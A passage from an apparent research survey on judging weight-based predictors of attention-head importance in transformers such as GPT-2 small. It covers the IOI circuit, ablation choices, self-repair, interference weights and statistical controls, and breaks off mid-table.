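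Some known links also have low scores. Duplicate-token and induction heads are reported to feed the keys of S-inhibition heads, but these links are missing from a diagram of the 30 strongest links on each route. The most prominent hub in GPT-2 small, head 4.7, is outside the IOI circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position, so it mostly reads from and writes to the same position. They leave open how much this adds, since the residual stream would carry the same information forward anyway.

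### Singular-vector tracing

The methods so far give one answer per model. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use SVD to get a different answer for each input. They apply it to the QK matrix, which splits the attention score between two tokens into 64 terms:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, (x_i^{\top} u_k)(v_k^{\top} x_j)$$

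For any one pair of tokens, most of these terms are small or cancel. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and keep the rest, usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. Call the set they keep $S$. They then estimate how much an earlier head contributed through token $i$ as

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^{\top} o_i$$

where $o_i$ is what that head wrote at the token. A matching formula with $v_k$ covers token $j$.

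Both $S$ and $o_i$ come from running the model, so this predictor is not strictly weight-based, although people sometimes group it with those that are. The weights supply 64 candidate directions, and the input determines which ones matter. Head 8.6 used much the same six or so directions whenever it attended strongly to one token and a completely different set when it didn't, which no single number computed from the head's weights could reflect.

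Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and traced backwards from the three name movers. At each step they kept the smallest group of earlier heads that accounted for 70% of the contributions. About half of the heads on the most frequent links were on the list by Wang and colleagues (precision 0.52), and these heads covered about two-thirds of that list (recall 0.69). Some of the extra heads may be real members of the circuit that the original search missed. Removing the signal on individual links almost always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening the signal made it better.

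In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) partly explain why the directions SVD produces might correspond to anything the model uses. They consider a head trained to attend whenever the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. They prove that if the features are spread evenly in all directions, the head's QK matrix ends up with a single component, which lines up exactly with the two features. In toy models, the alignment also held for 20 pairs of features at once. This supports using SVD on QK matrices, but it doesn't directly cover the components that Merullo and colleagues found, which come from OV matrices.

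*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improves the tracing method and applies it to more models. The new version evaluates every combination of an earlier component and a direction, and counts a signal only if removing it would lower the attention weight itself. On IOI, this cut the average traced graph from 639 links to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. It also revealed that the circuit varies with the prompt. In GPT-2 small the circuit depends heavily on which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on the wording. A weight-only score gives one ranking for all of these prompts, so it can at best match their average.

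### Transformer Connectomics

*Transformer Connectomics* borrows its methods from neuroscience, where researchers compare the brain's wiring with the activity of its regions. For wiring, Li and colleagues use the numerator of the composition score without dividing by the norms, and add up the three routes:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \lVert W_{OV}^{\top} W_{QK}' \rVert_F + \lVert W_{OV}^{\top} W_{QK}'^{\top} \rVert_F + \lVert W_{OV}^{\top} W_{OV}'^{\top} \rVert_F$$

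Primes mark the later head. Without the division, a head with large weights tends to have strong links to everything it can reach, so this matrix reflects both how well two heads match and how large their weights are.

To measure activity, they record the length of the vector that each head writes at each token of ordinary text, and correlate these lengths between heads. Their preferred version first removes the influence of the residual stream's size, which affects every head at once. An algorithm then groups heads that are active together into communities.

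Li and colleagues compared these activity-based communities with the seven classes of IOI heads using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The NMI was 0.41 for the simple correlations and 0.37 for the preferred version, against 0.05 for a model with random weights. They did not report the same test for the wiring matrix, so the 0.41 is not evidence that weights reveal the IOI circuit.

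Shuffling the class labels while keeping the communities fixed gave an average NMI of about 0.17, which is a fairer baseline than 0.05. The real values are still well above this baseline, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.002. The calculation includes only the 26 heads already known to belong to the circuit, so it tests whether activity can sort those heads by role, not whether it can distinguish them from the other 118. Depth may also account for some of the success, because heads in the same layer tend to be active together and most IOI classes occupy neighbouring layers.

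Li and colleagues also measured how closely wiring and activity agree by correlating the two matrices over all pairs in which an earlier head can feed a later one. They did this for the whole model and for its early, middle and late thirds.

| Model | Whole model | Strongest agreement | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.20, in middle and late layers | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40, in early layers | −0.07 |
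| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.17, in early layers | 0.01 |

In the late layers of GPT-2 small, where the name movers are, strongly linked heads have a slight tendency to be active together, but in the late layers of Pythia-160M they have none. The two models have the same width and the same number of layers and heads. They differ in training data, training procedure and position encoding, and Li and colleagues can't say which of these is responsible for the difference in results. This difference is a reason to be cautious about weight-based prediction. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation in activity unexplained, and being active together is only weak evidence that one head affects another.

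### Connection, type and importance

These methods produce answers to different questions, and a good answer to one is easy to mistake for an answer to another.

| Question | What the method returns | Examples | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one head feed another? | a number for each pair of heads | composition score, projection kernel, wiring matrix | patching that one link |
| What kind of head is it? | a label or profile for each head | copying test on the OV matrix, MAPS | the head's behaviour on real text |
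| How much does the model rely on it? | a number for each head and behaviour | usually derived from one of the others | ablation |

MAPS, from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), is clearly a method for identifying a head's type. It uses the weights to estimate how strongly each head implements a given operation and to list the operations a head mainly performs. Its estimates correlate strongly with what the heads output when the model runs. Measures of QK matrix asymmetry, such as Li's, also describe a head's type.

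A head's type doesn't determine its importance, because a model can have several heads of the same type and rely on only some of them. For example, the IOI circuit's eight backup name movers contribute little while the three name movers are intact. If a detector of copying heads ranked both groups highly, ablating the heads one at a time would make most of its predictions look wrong.

To measure importance, a researcher has to convert link scores for pairs of heads into scores for single heads. They might add up a head's links, take the strongest one, or count how often the head is another head's best match, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do to find hubs. Each method gives a different ranking, and all of them are affected by the head's layer. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 1 has 12 possible sources and 120 possible targets, while a head in layer 11 has 132 sources and no targets. Summing outgoing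 links therefore favours early heads, and summing incoming links favours late ones. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so a sum of incoming links would rank them fairly high even if the link scores were random. Yamagiwa and colleagues considered dividing by the number of candidates but decided against it because it inflated the incoming scores of early heads.

### Why a large weight need not matter

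Even a perfect measure of connection would not measure importance, mainly because of interference. A model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. Strengthening one useful connection therefore creates or strengthens others as a side effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) defines an interference weight as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

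The model is a transformer with one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Multiplying out its matrices gives a separate number, called a virtual weight, for every direct connection between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The model has about 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million parameters, so training can't set each virtual weight independently.

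The token "IN" is the clearest example. Its largest direct connection to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight therefore makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one, even though it looks like a learned word completion. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with this connection.

To find out how common this is, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

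$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits on input $x$, and the variance over tokens is weighted by their predicted probabilities $p$. A large contribution to the logit of a very unlikely token therefore adds little to the variance. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in prediction error when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness is the same idea as causal importance, applied to a single connection and to general text.

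Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was the largest of its kind but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights, which pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, were very helpful. Magnitude is a usable guide for some parts of the model and a bad one for others, and it isn't possible to tell which parts are which from the weights.

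A connection with a large weight can be unimportant for several reasons. Its source and target may never be active together. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, unused across millions of tokens. Other connections may outweigh it, as happens with "utions". Inputs arriving by another route may also cancel its effect. For example, one feature in the small model responds to line breaks, but its largest inputs came from token positions. Inputs arriving through attention almost exactly offset these, so the total was roughly constant and carried very little information about position.

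*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar gap inside attention. One piece of a layer-1 query matrix responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be", but removing it makes no difference on some of those words. It affects attention only when a piece of the key matrix that matches it in the weights is also active on an earlier token, which depends on the text.

Applying this to links between heads is an inference, because Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer model, where no head can feed another. GPT-2 small does have the conditions that cause interference. Its 144 heads write to 64 dimensions each, or 9,216 in total, but the stream has only 768, so most heads must overlap with many others whether or not the overlap is useful. Head 8.3 may be an example of interference, because it has the strongest link to 9.9 but a negligible effect on IOI. The link could also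 be a useful connection that serves some other behaviour, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the two.

Turner and colleagues also compared pruning by effectiveness with pruning by size alone. When they deleted virtual weights starting with the least effective, they could remove 70% of them and raise prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, on a model whose error was around 3.3. Deleting the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning. But estimating effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of text, and the reason for reading importance from weights is to avoid that kind of computation.

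## Choosing the measure of importance the score must predict

A weight-based score has to be tested against a measure of importance obtained by running the model. The researcher can take a published circuit and check whether the score ranks its heads above the rest, or measure each head's causal importance by ablation and check whether the score ranks the heads in the same order. Errors in either measure limit what the test can show.

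The effect of removing a single head can disagree sharply with the published list of heads in the circuit about which heads are important. A score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing one head at a time would rank many of the IOI circuit's eight backup name movers low, and these low rankings would count as failures in a test against the published list.

### Published membership or measured importance

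A published list is ready to use, and anyone can compare several scores against it. The IOI list also includes heads, such as the backups, that one round of ablations would miss. But a list counts all its heads equally. When Wang and colleagues tested whether each head was necessary, removing some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, even after other heads had been removed. Those heads count as much on the list as name mover 9.9. Lists this detailed also exist for only a few behaviours in a few models.

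Measured importance distinguishes heads that matter a lot from heads that matter a little. Researchers can measure it in any model that performs the behaviour, and repeat the measurement on new prompts to see how stable it is. Its weakness is that the result depends on how they remove the head, how they score the output, and which other heads remain.

Measured importance is the better main target because most claims beyond GPT-2 small concern models with no published list. Where a list exists, membership in it is still a useful second check, especially for backups.

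### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this can harm the model. The first, deletion, is the loss of information the head was supplying, and only this harm reflects what the head contributed. The second, spoofing, happens when the replacement misleads later layers, either because it resembles the output for a different sentence or because it conflicts with information from other components.

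To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction when the head always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. A randomly chosen replacement does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. The drawback is that finding $a^*$ takes a separate optimisation for each component and task.

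Li and Janson compared six methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. The two sentences share almost all their words, so the replacement is unlikely to disrupt later layers.

| What replaces the output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Typical damage, relative to optimal ablation |
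|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 9.0 times |
| Output on another prompt from the task | 0.828 | 5.6 times |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 3.0 times |
| Average over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 3.2 times |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 1 |
| Counterfactual output | 1 | 1.1 times |

Zero ablation therefore mostly measures spoofing, at least for the typical component. A weight-based score that reproduced zero ablation's ranking exactly would have a correlation of only 0.59 with counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is also imperfect, because its replacement still carries some information about the original sentence. But optimal ablation works differently and gives a similar ranking, which is some evidence that both mainly measure deletion.

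Zero and mean ablation can identify different heads as the most important. In layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, one feature is active on the second occurrence of a repeated token. Setting head 3 of that layer to zero lowers the feature's activity by 57%, so head 3 looks like its main source. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raises the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation, a rise of 14%, comes from head 2, which has almost no effect under zero ablation. This example covers one feature in one layer and measures the feature's activity, not the model's answer, but anyone testing a predictor on it would reach opposite conclusions about head 3 depending on which ablation they used.

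Some of the disagreement between zero and mean ablation arises because they remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean ablation, when the average is taken over sentences with other names, preserves the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that information too. A head that helps the model expect a name, without affecting which name, would therefore correctly be rated important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

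Miller and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on tiny transformers that are compiled from a program instead of trained, so the true algorithm is known. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the model, whereas substituting the activity from another input changes nothing. An earlier benchmark included the connection in its answer key but graded search methods based on substitution, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A weight-based score could also fail a test because of such a mismatch.

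### Prompts, connections and averages

Miller and colleagues also went back to the 87% of the logit difference that the IOI circuit keeps on its own. They found that the figure depends on several choices that look minor:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. With the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activity from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating every token position.
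- It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.
- It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average replacement.
- Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than dividing one average logit difference by another.

The figure also varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. Ratios become this extreme when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, so a ratio of averages is safer for testing a predictor.

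These results concern a whole circuit, but a researcher who ablates single heads has to make most of the same choices. They must also decide whether the sign of a head's effect counts. Removing a negative name mover, such as head 10.7 or 11.10, increases the logit difference. These heads belong at the bottom of the ranking if importance means the fall in logit difference, but near the top if it means the size of the change. A score computed from weights may identify heads that strongly affect the output without distinguishing those that help from those that hurt, so the definition of importance could determine whether the score passes the test.

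### When other heads take over

Ablation also changes how the rest of the model behaves. Wang and colleagues discovered this through the backup name movers and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

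They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures of importance. A layer's direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when every other layer keeps its original output. Its total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond. Apart from a scaling factor, the two are related by

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{change in what later layers contribute}$$

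For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer and lowered it less after the ablation.

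Neither measure is right for every head. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. A key based on direct effects would therefore miss the IOI circuit's previous-token heads. A key based on total effects would understate heads with good backups. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the ones whose ablation is most likely to do little harm.

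Direct effects may be even less reliable in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer has just written, even when nothing is ablated. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 (zero would mean they were unrelated) and in some cases reached −0.4. The researchers studied whole layers, so the size of the cancellation for single heads is unknown, but a head in Llama could have a large direct effect that the next layer mostly removes. The cancellation is absent from GPT-2, so validating direct effects on GPT-2 small would not reveal this problem.

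### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the importance that self-repair hides. On the paper's IOI prompts, removing the three name-mover heads lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

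Their method ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after the name movers are gone, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the candidate head, $S$ is the set of name movers, and $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A backup head has a small effect when the name movers are intact and a large one after they are ablated. An irrelevant head has a small effect in both conditions, and a head that matters equally in both scores zero.

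Gong and colleagues tested how well conditional co-ablation separates the eight published backups from the other 133 candidate heads. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup outscores a random non-backup, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation and 0.665 for the best measure taken from the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads with matching depth and effect on the output, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

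Even a score of 0.941 can still allow many false positives, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with about 0.06 for a random ranking. Someone must also specify the name movers before the method can be used. On other groups of heads, including some for copying repeated text, growth agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method therefore works well for the IOI backups but less well elsewhere.

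Gong and colleagues also prove that, when the rest of the model is intact, a completely dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant head in its activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The proof doesn't cover the head's weights. A dormant name mover could still have an OV matrix that copies names, so a weight-based score could detect a backup that single-head ablation misses.

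### Removing several heads at once

Self-repair is one reason single-head tests understate the importance of a group of heads. Several heads can also contribute to the same signal, so removing one leaves enough of it for the model to succeed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to recall a secret code from earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer attend strongly to the code. Xu set them to zero, separately and together.

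| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four comparison heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 |

The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but the joint loss is 0.69. Removing head 3 alone left accuracy at 0.831, the same as removing a random set of heads from the same layer. A researcher who measured importance with single-head tests would probably mark head 3 as unimportant and penalise a score that ranked it highly.

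The joint test shows that the group matters, but not that head 3 does, because heads 14 and 15 together might account for most of the loss. Testing head 3 requires removing it after the other three, as conditional co-ablation does. Accuracy also exaggerates the contrast. Removing each head may weaken the right answer by a similar amount, but accuracy falls only when a wrong answer scores higher. A continuous measure such as logit difference would show how much of the contrast comes from this threshold.

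Testing every group of heads is impractical, since four heads out of 144 can be chosen in about 17 million ways. A workable compromise is to measure the effect of removing each head alone, measure it again after removing the heads most likely to be masking its effect, and then remove the score's top-ranked heads together. Choosing the size of that group in advance prevents the researcher from picking whichever size gives the best result.

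### How reliable are the IOI labels?

The published list of IOI heads came from one set of prompts, one kind of ablation and several cut-offs. Even its length is ambiguous, because the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 26 heads but the classes described in its main text add up to 23. The difference is the three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

Three heads can be enough to change whether a score passes. Suppose a score places each of the 23 agreed heads above an outsider 80% of the time but ranks the three weaker heads last. Its ROC-AUC is about 0.80 with the 23-head key and 0.71 with the 26-head key, so with a pass mark of 0.80 it would pass only with the 23-head key.

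Matching the full model's performance isn't enough to decide which list of heads is right. Wang and colleagues tried a circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. They still preferred the longer list because the shorter one diverged from the model more easily when they removed further heads. By that standard, the published backups may not be the best eight. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost. The losses differed by 0.30 with the published backups and by 0.24 with the eight heads their method chose.

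The list holds up better when the prompts change. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences that repeat the right name, such as "Mary was happy", before "John gave a drink to". Both names then appear twice, so discarding the repeated name should no longer work. In another version, the right name appears three times.

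| Times the right name appears | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The circuit's definition lets the duplicate-token heads work only at the second "John", and the ablation blocks their response to the repeated "Mary". This steers the circuit, but not the full model, towards the right answer.

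When they repeated the search on the new prompts, they recovered all 26 heads and no others, with 10 extra connections for one version and 20 for the other. The ratios became 0.765 and 0.778. This is encouraging for a test of which heads matter, but less so for a test of links between heads. The new prompts closely resemble the original ones, though, and the search began from the published circuit, so it may have favoured the same heads.

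A stricter test suggests the account of how the heads interact is incomplete. One of the researchers who mapped the circuit later applied causal scrubbing, which replaces activity on every path that should not matter if the explanation is right. With the MLPs free to operate on every path of the circuit, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. When the test preserved only direct connections between the circuit's heads, the model kept 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points. With 100 examples, the standard error is about 6 points, so the average is clearly above zero. The wide spread means the explanation works much better for some prompts than for others. The researcher concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths also mattered.

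### One behaviour can have many circuits

The search for a circuit may also have no unique right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". The study used tokens from four frequency bands, from common to rare, plus a mixed control. It ran an automated circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

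Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and circuits for different bands contained different connections. But connections found in only one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands, which suggests that they weren't specialised. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well. The tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than one or two percentage points, but they did detect separate mechanisms in small models trained to have them.

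The result also depends on where the search stops. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports how many connections an IOI circuit needs to reproduce a chosen share of the model's performance. A standard model needed 512 connections for 70%, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. A version trained to resist adversarial inputs needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000, so its circuit was larger than the standard model's at 70% but smaller at 90% and 95%.

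Both studies concern connections, and lists of heads may be more stable. Still, a score that misses part of one published circuit might have identified an equally good alternative circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Doing the same for heads would give a better reference list, and the share of runs that include a head would indicate how confident we can be in its label.

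### Fixing the key before computing the score

With this many reasonable choices, a researcher who sees the score first can usually find a key that suits it. The remedy is to settle the key in this order, and only then compute the score:

1. **Define the behaviour and its metric.** For IOI, this could be the average logit difference between the two names. State whether importance means a fall in the metric or a change in either direction, and whether later layers may respond.
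2. **Choose the prompts.** Balance the order of the names, use separate prompts to compute the replacement values, and include at least one changed format. Check that the model can do the task in every format.
3. **Choose the ablation.** Counterfactual ablation is a good default when matched prompts are easy to write, and optimal ablation when they aren't. Zero ablation is a poor sole choice. Specify whether the ablation applies to whole heads or to connections, and at which token positions.
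4. **Plan for backups and groups.** List the heads to remove before measuring the others again, and the number of top-ranked heads to remove together.
5. **Measure importance a second way.** Use another ablation that addresses the same question, on fresh prompts, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of results.

The correlation from the last step is the practical ceiling for the score. In the IOI comparison by Li and Janson, the kind of average that Wang and colleagues used correlated at 0.83 with counterfactual ablation. A weight-based score that reached 0.80 against counterfactual ablation would therefore be nearly as informative as a second experiment, while a score of 0.40 would be far below the ceiling. Those figures include MLPs, so a test on heads alone needs its own ceiling.

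A score can correlate more strongly with either measure than the two measures correlate with each other. If the measures have equal and independent errors, and their correlation is $r$, a perfect predictor of the underlying importance would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{r}$ with either of them, which is 0.91 for $r = 0.83$. If the measures share errors, for example because both miss the same backups, $r$ will be too high and the measures will look more reliable than they are. Repeating the measurement with the name movers removed checks for missed backups. Reporting the score's correlation with both measures, next to their correlation with each other, lets a reader see whether errors in the measures could explain a poor result.

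## Testing the score inside one model: baselines, controls and error bars

Suppose a researcher takes the 26 published IOI heads as the answer key, computes a weight-based score for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and gets an AUROC (also called ROC-AUC) of 0.65. That is modestly better than chance, which is 0.5, but ranking the heads by layer number alone does better.

### What chance produces

If the score has nothing to do with the circuit, the circuit heads fall at random places in the ranking. With $m$ circuit heads and $n$ others, the AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard error of

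$$\mathrm{SE}_0 = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{145}{12 \times 26 \times 118}} \approx 0.063$$

An AUROC of 0.65 is therefore 2.4 standard errors above chance, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.017.

A simpler statistic is the number of circuit heads in the top ten. A random ranking would put $10 \times 26/144$, or about 1.8, there on average. It would put four or more there about 8% of the time and five or more about 2% of the time, so a score needs at least five to pass at the 5% level. The count is easy to understand but ignores the order of the other 134 heads, so both statistics are worth reporting.

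### Heads in a layer are not independent

The formula assumes that the 144 heads are independent, but heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and were trained together, so their scores tend to be similar. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of a statistic. Dividing 144 by the design effect gives the effective number of heads, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect corrects it for clustering.

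Li reports design effects of 3.6 to 6.9 for a partial correlation, so applying them to an AUROC, a different statistic, is only an illustration.

| Design effect | Effective heads | Standard error | Standard errors above chance at 0.65 | AUROC needed to pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent heads) | 144 | 0.063 | 2.4 | 0.62 |
| 3.6 | 40 | 0.119 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 6.9 | 21 | 0.165 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

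With either correction, the result is no longer distinguishable from chance.

The right correction for this test could be smaller, because clustering by layer inflates the error of an AUROC only to the extent that both the scores and the circuit's membership cluster. The number of IOI heads per layer ranges from none in layer 1 to six in layer 10, which is only somewhat more uneven than a random draw of 26 heads would be. A researcher can estimate the error directly by resampling whole layers instead of single heads, although 12 layers give only a rough estimate.

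### The cost of trying many scores

A researcher rarely tries only one score. The composition score can use queries, keys or values, with or without division by the matrix norms. To turn links into head scores, a researcher can use incoming or outgoing links and take their sum, their maximum or the number above a cut-off. These choices alone give 36 versions of the score.

If 20 useless scores are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

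$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The best of the 20 would average an AUROC of about 0.62 even if the heads were independent. With a design effect of 3.6, it would average about 0.72, well above the 0.65 in the example.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. The example's p-value of 1.7% is above that threshold even before any allowance for clustering. Li and colleagues used the same correction when they tested five predictions about Llama-3.1-8B, requiring each to pass at 1%. They wrote the predictions down before collecting any data from that model.

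A Bonferroni correction is too strict when the scores are variants of one formula, because they tend to succeed and fail together. A better method is to shuffle the circuit labels many times, compute every variant's AUROC on each shuffle, and record the highest. The researcher then compares the highest real AUROC with these recorded values. This accounts for the number of variants and their similarity, but only if the researcher includes every variant they tried, even those abandoned early.

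*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis without correcting for multiple tests, they found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the problem in a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Of the many combinations of layer and activation pattern tested, some correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests.

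Scores for links involve far more tests. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed composition scores for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small that could communicate. (Richard Zhe Wang was not among the researchers who mapped the IOI circuit.) There are 9,504 such pairs with three routes each, which makes 28,512 candidate links. If every link were useless, testing each at the 5% significance level would still select about 1,430.

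Wang instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected links that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values on each route from smallest to largest and selects the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m}$$

This selected 1,051 links. If the p-values are right, at most about 5% of those links should be false. Whether the p-values are right depends on how the researcher models chance.

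### Depth, weight norm and other simple baselines

Half of the 26 IOI heads are in the last three layers, which contain only a quarter of the model's heads. Ranking heads by layer number, latest first, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.68 on the published list. The score in the example has an AUROC of 0.65, so it does worse than a ranking that doesn't use the weights.

This matters because depth enters many weight-based scores by accident, as it does when a sum of incoming links favours late heads.

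The simplest remedy is to compare each circuit head only with the other heads in its own layer. Depth then scores exactly 0.5. Only 226 of the original 3,068 pairs remain, but the standard error under random shuffling within layers rises only slightly, to 0.069, because the comparison also removes the variation between layers. If the example's score remained at 0.65, it would be 2.2 standard errors above chance, and depth could not be the reason. If it fell to 0.52, most of its apparent success would have come from depth.

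Weight norm is another baseline that requires no prompts. The researcher can rank heads by the Frobenius norm of their OV matrix, and separately by that of their QK matrix. This comparison is especially important for scores that don't divide by the norms, such as the wiring strength that Li and colleagues use. If a plain norm predicts importance as well as the score does, calculating how two heads align has added nothing to the prediction.

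A score can also beat depth and norm separately and still add little to the two combined. To check this, the researcher can predict each head's ablation effect from depth and norm, then measure how much adding the score improves the prediction. Li made a similar comparison between two weight-based measures in GPT-2 small. A simple measure of asymmetry in the QK matrix explained 0.1% of the variation in the effects of ablating parts of that matrix. Adding a more elaborate measure, based on eigenvalues, raised this to 2.8%, but the sign was the opposite of the one expected. Both measures were strongly related to head type but nearly useless for predicting importance.

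### Null models and what each rules out

A null model keeps some properties of the network and randomises the rest. If the score does just as well on the randomised version, the properties that remain are enough to explain its success.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
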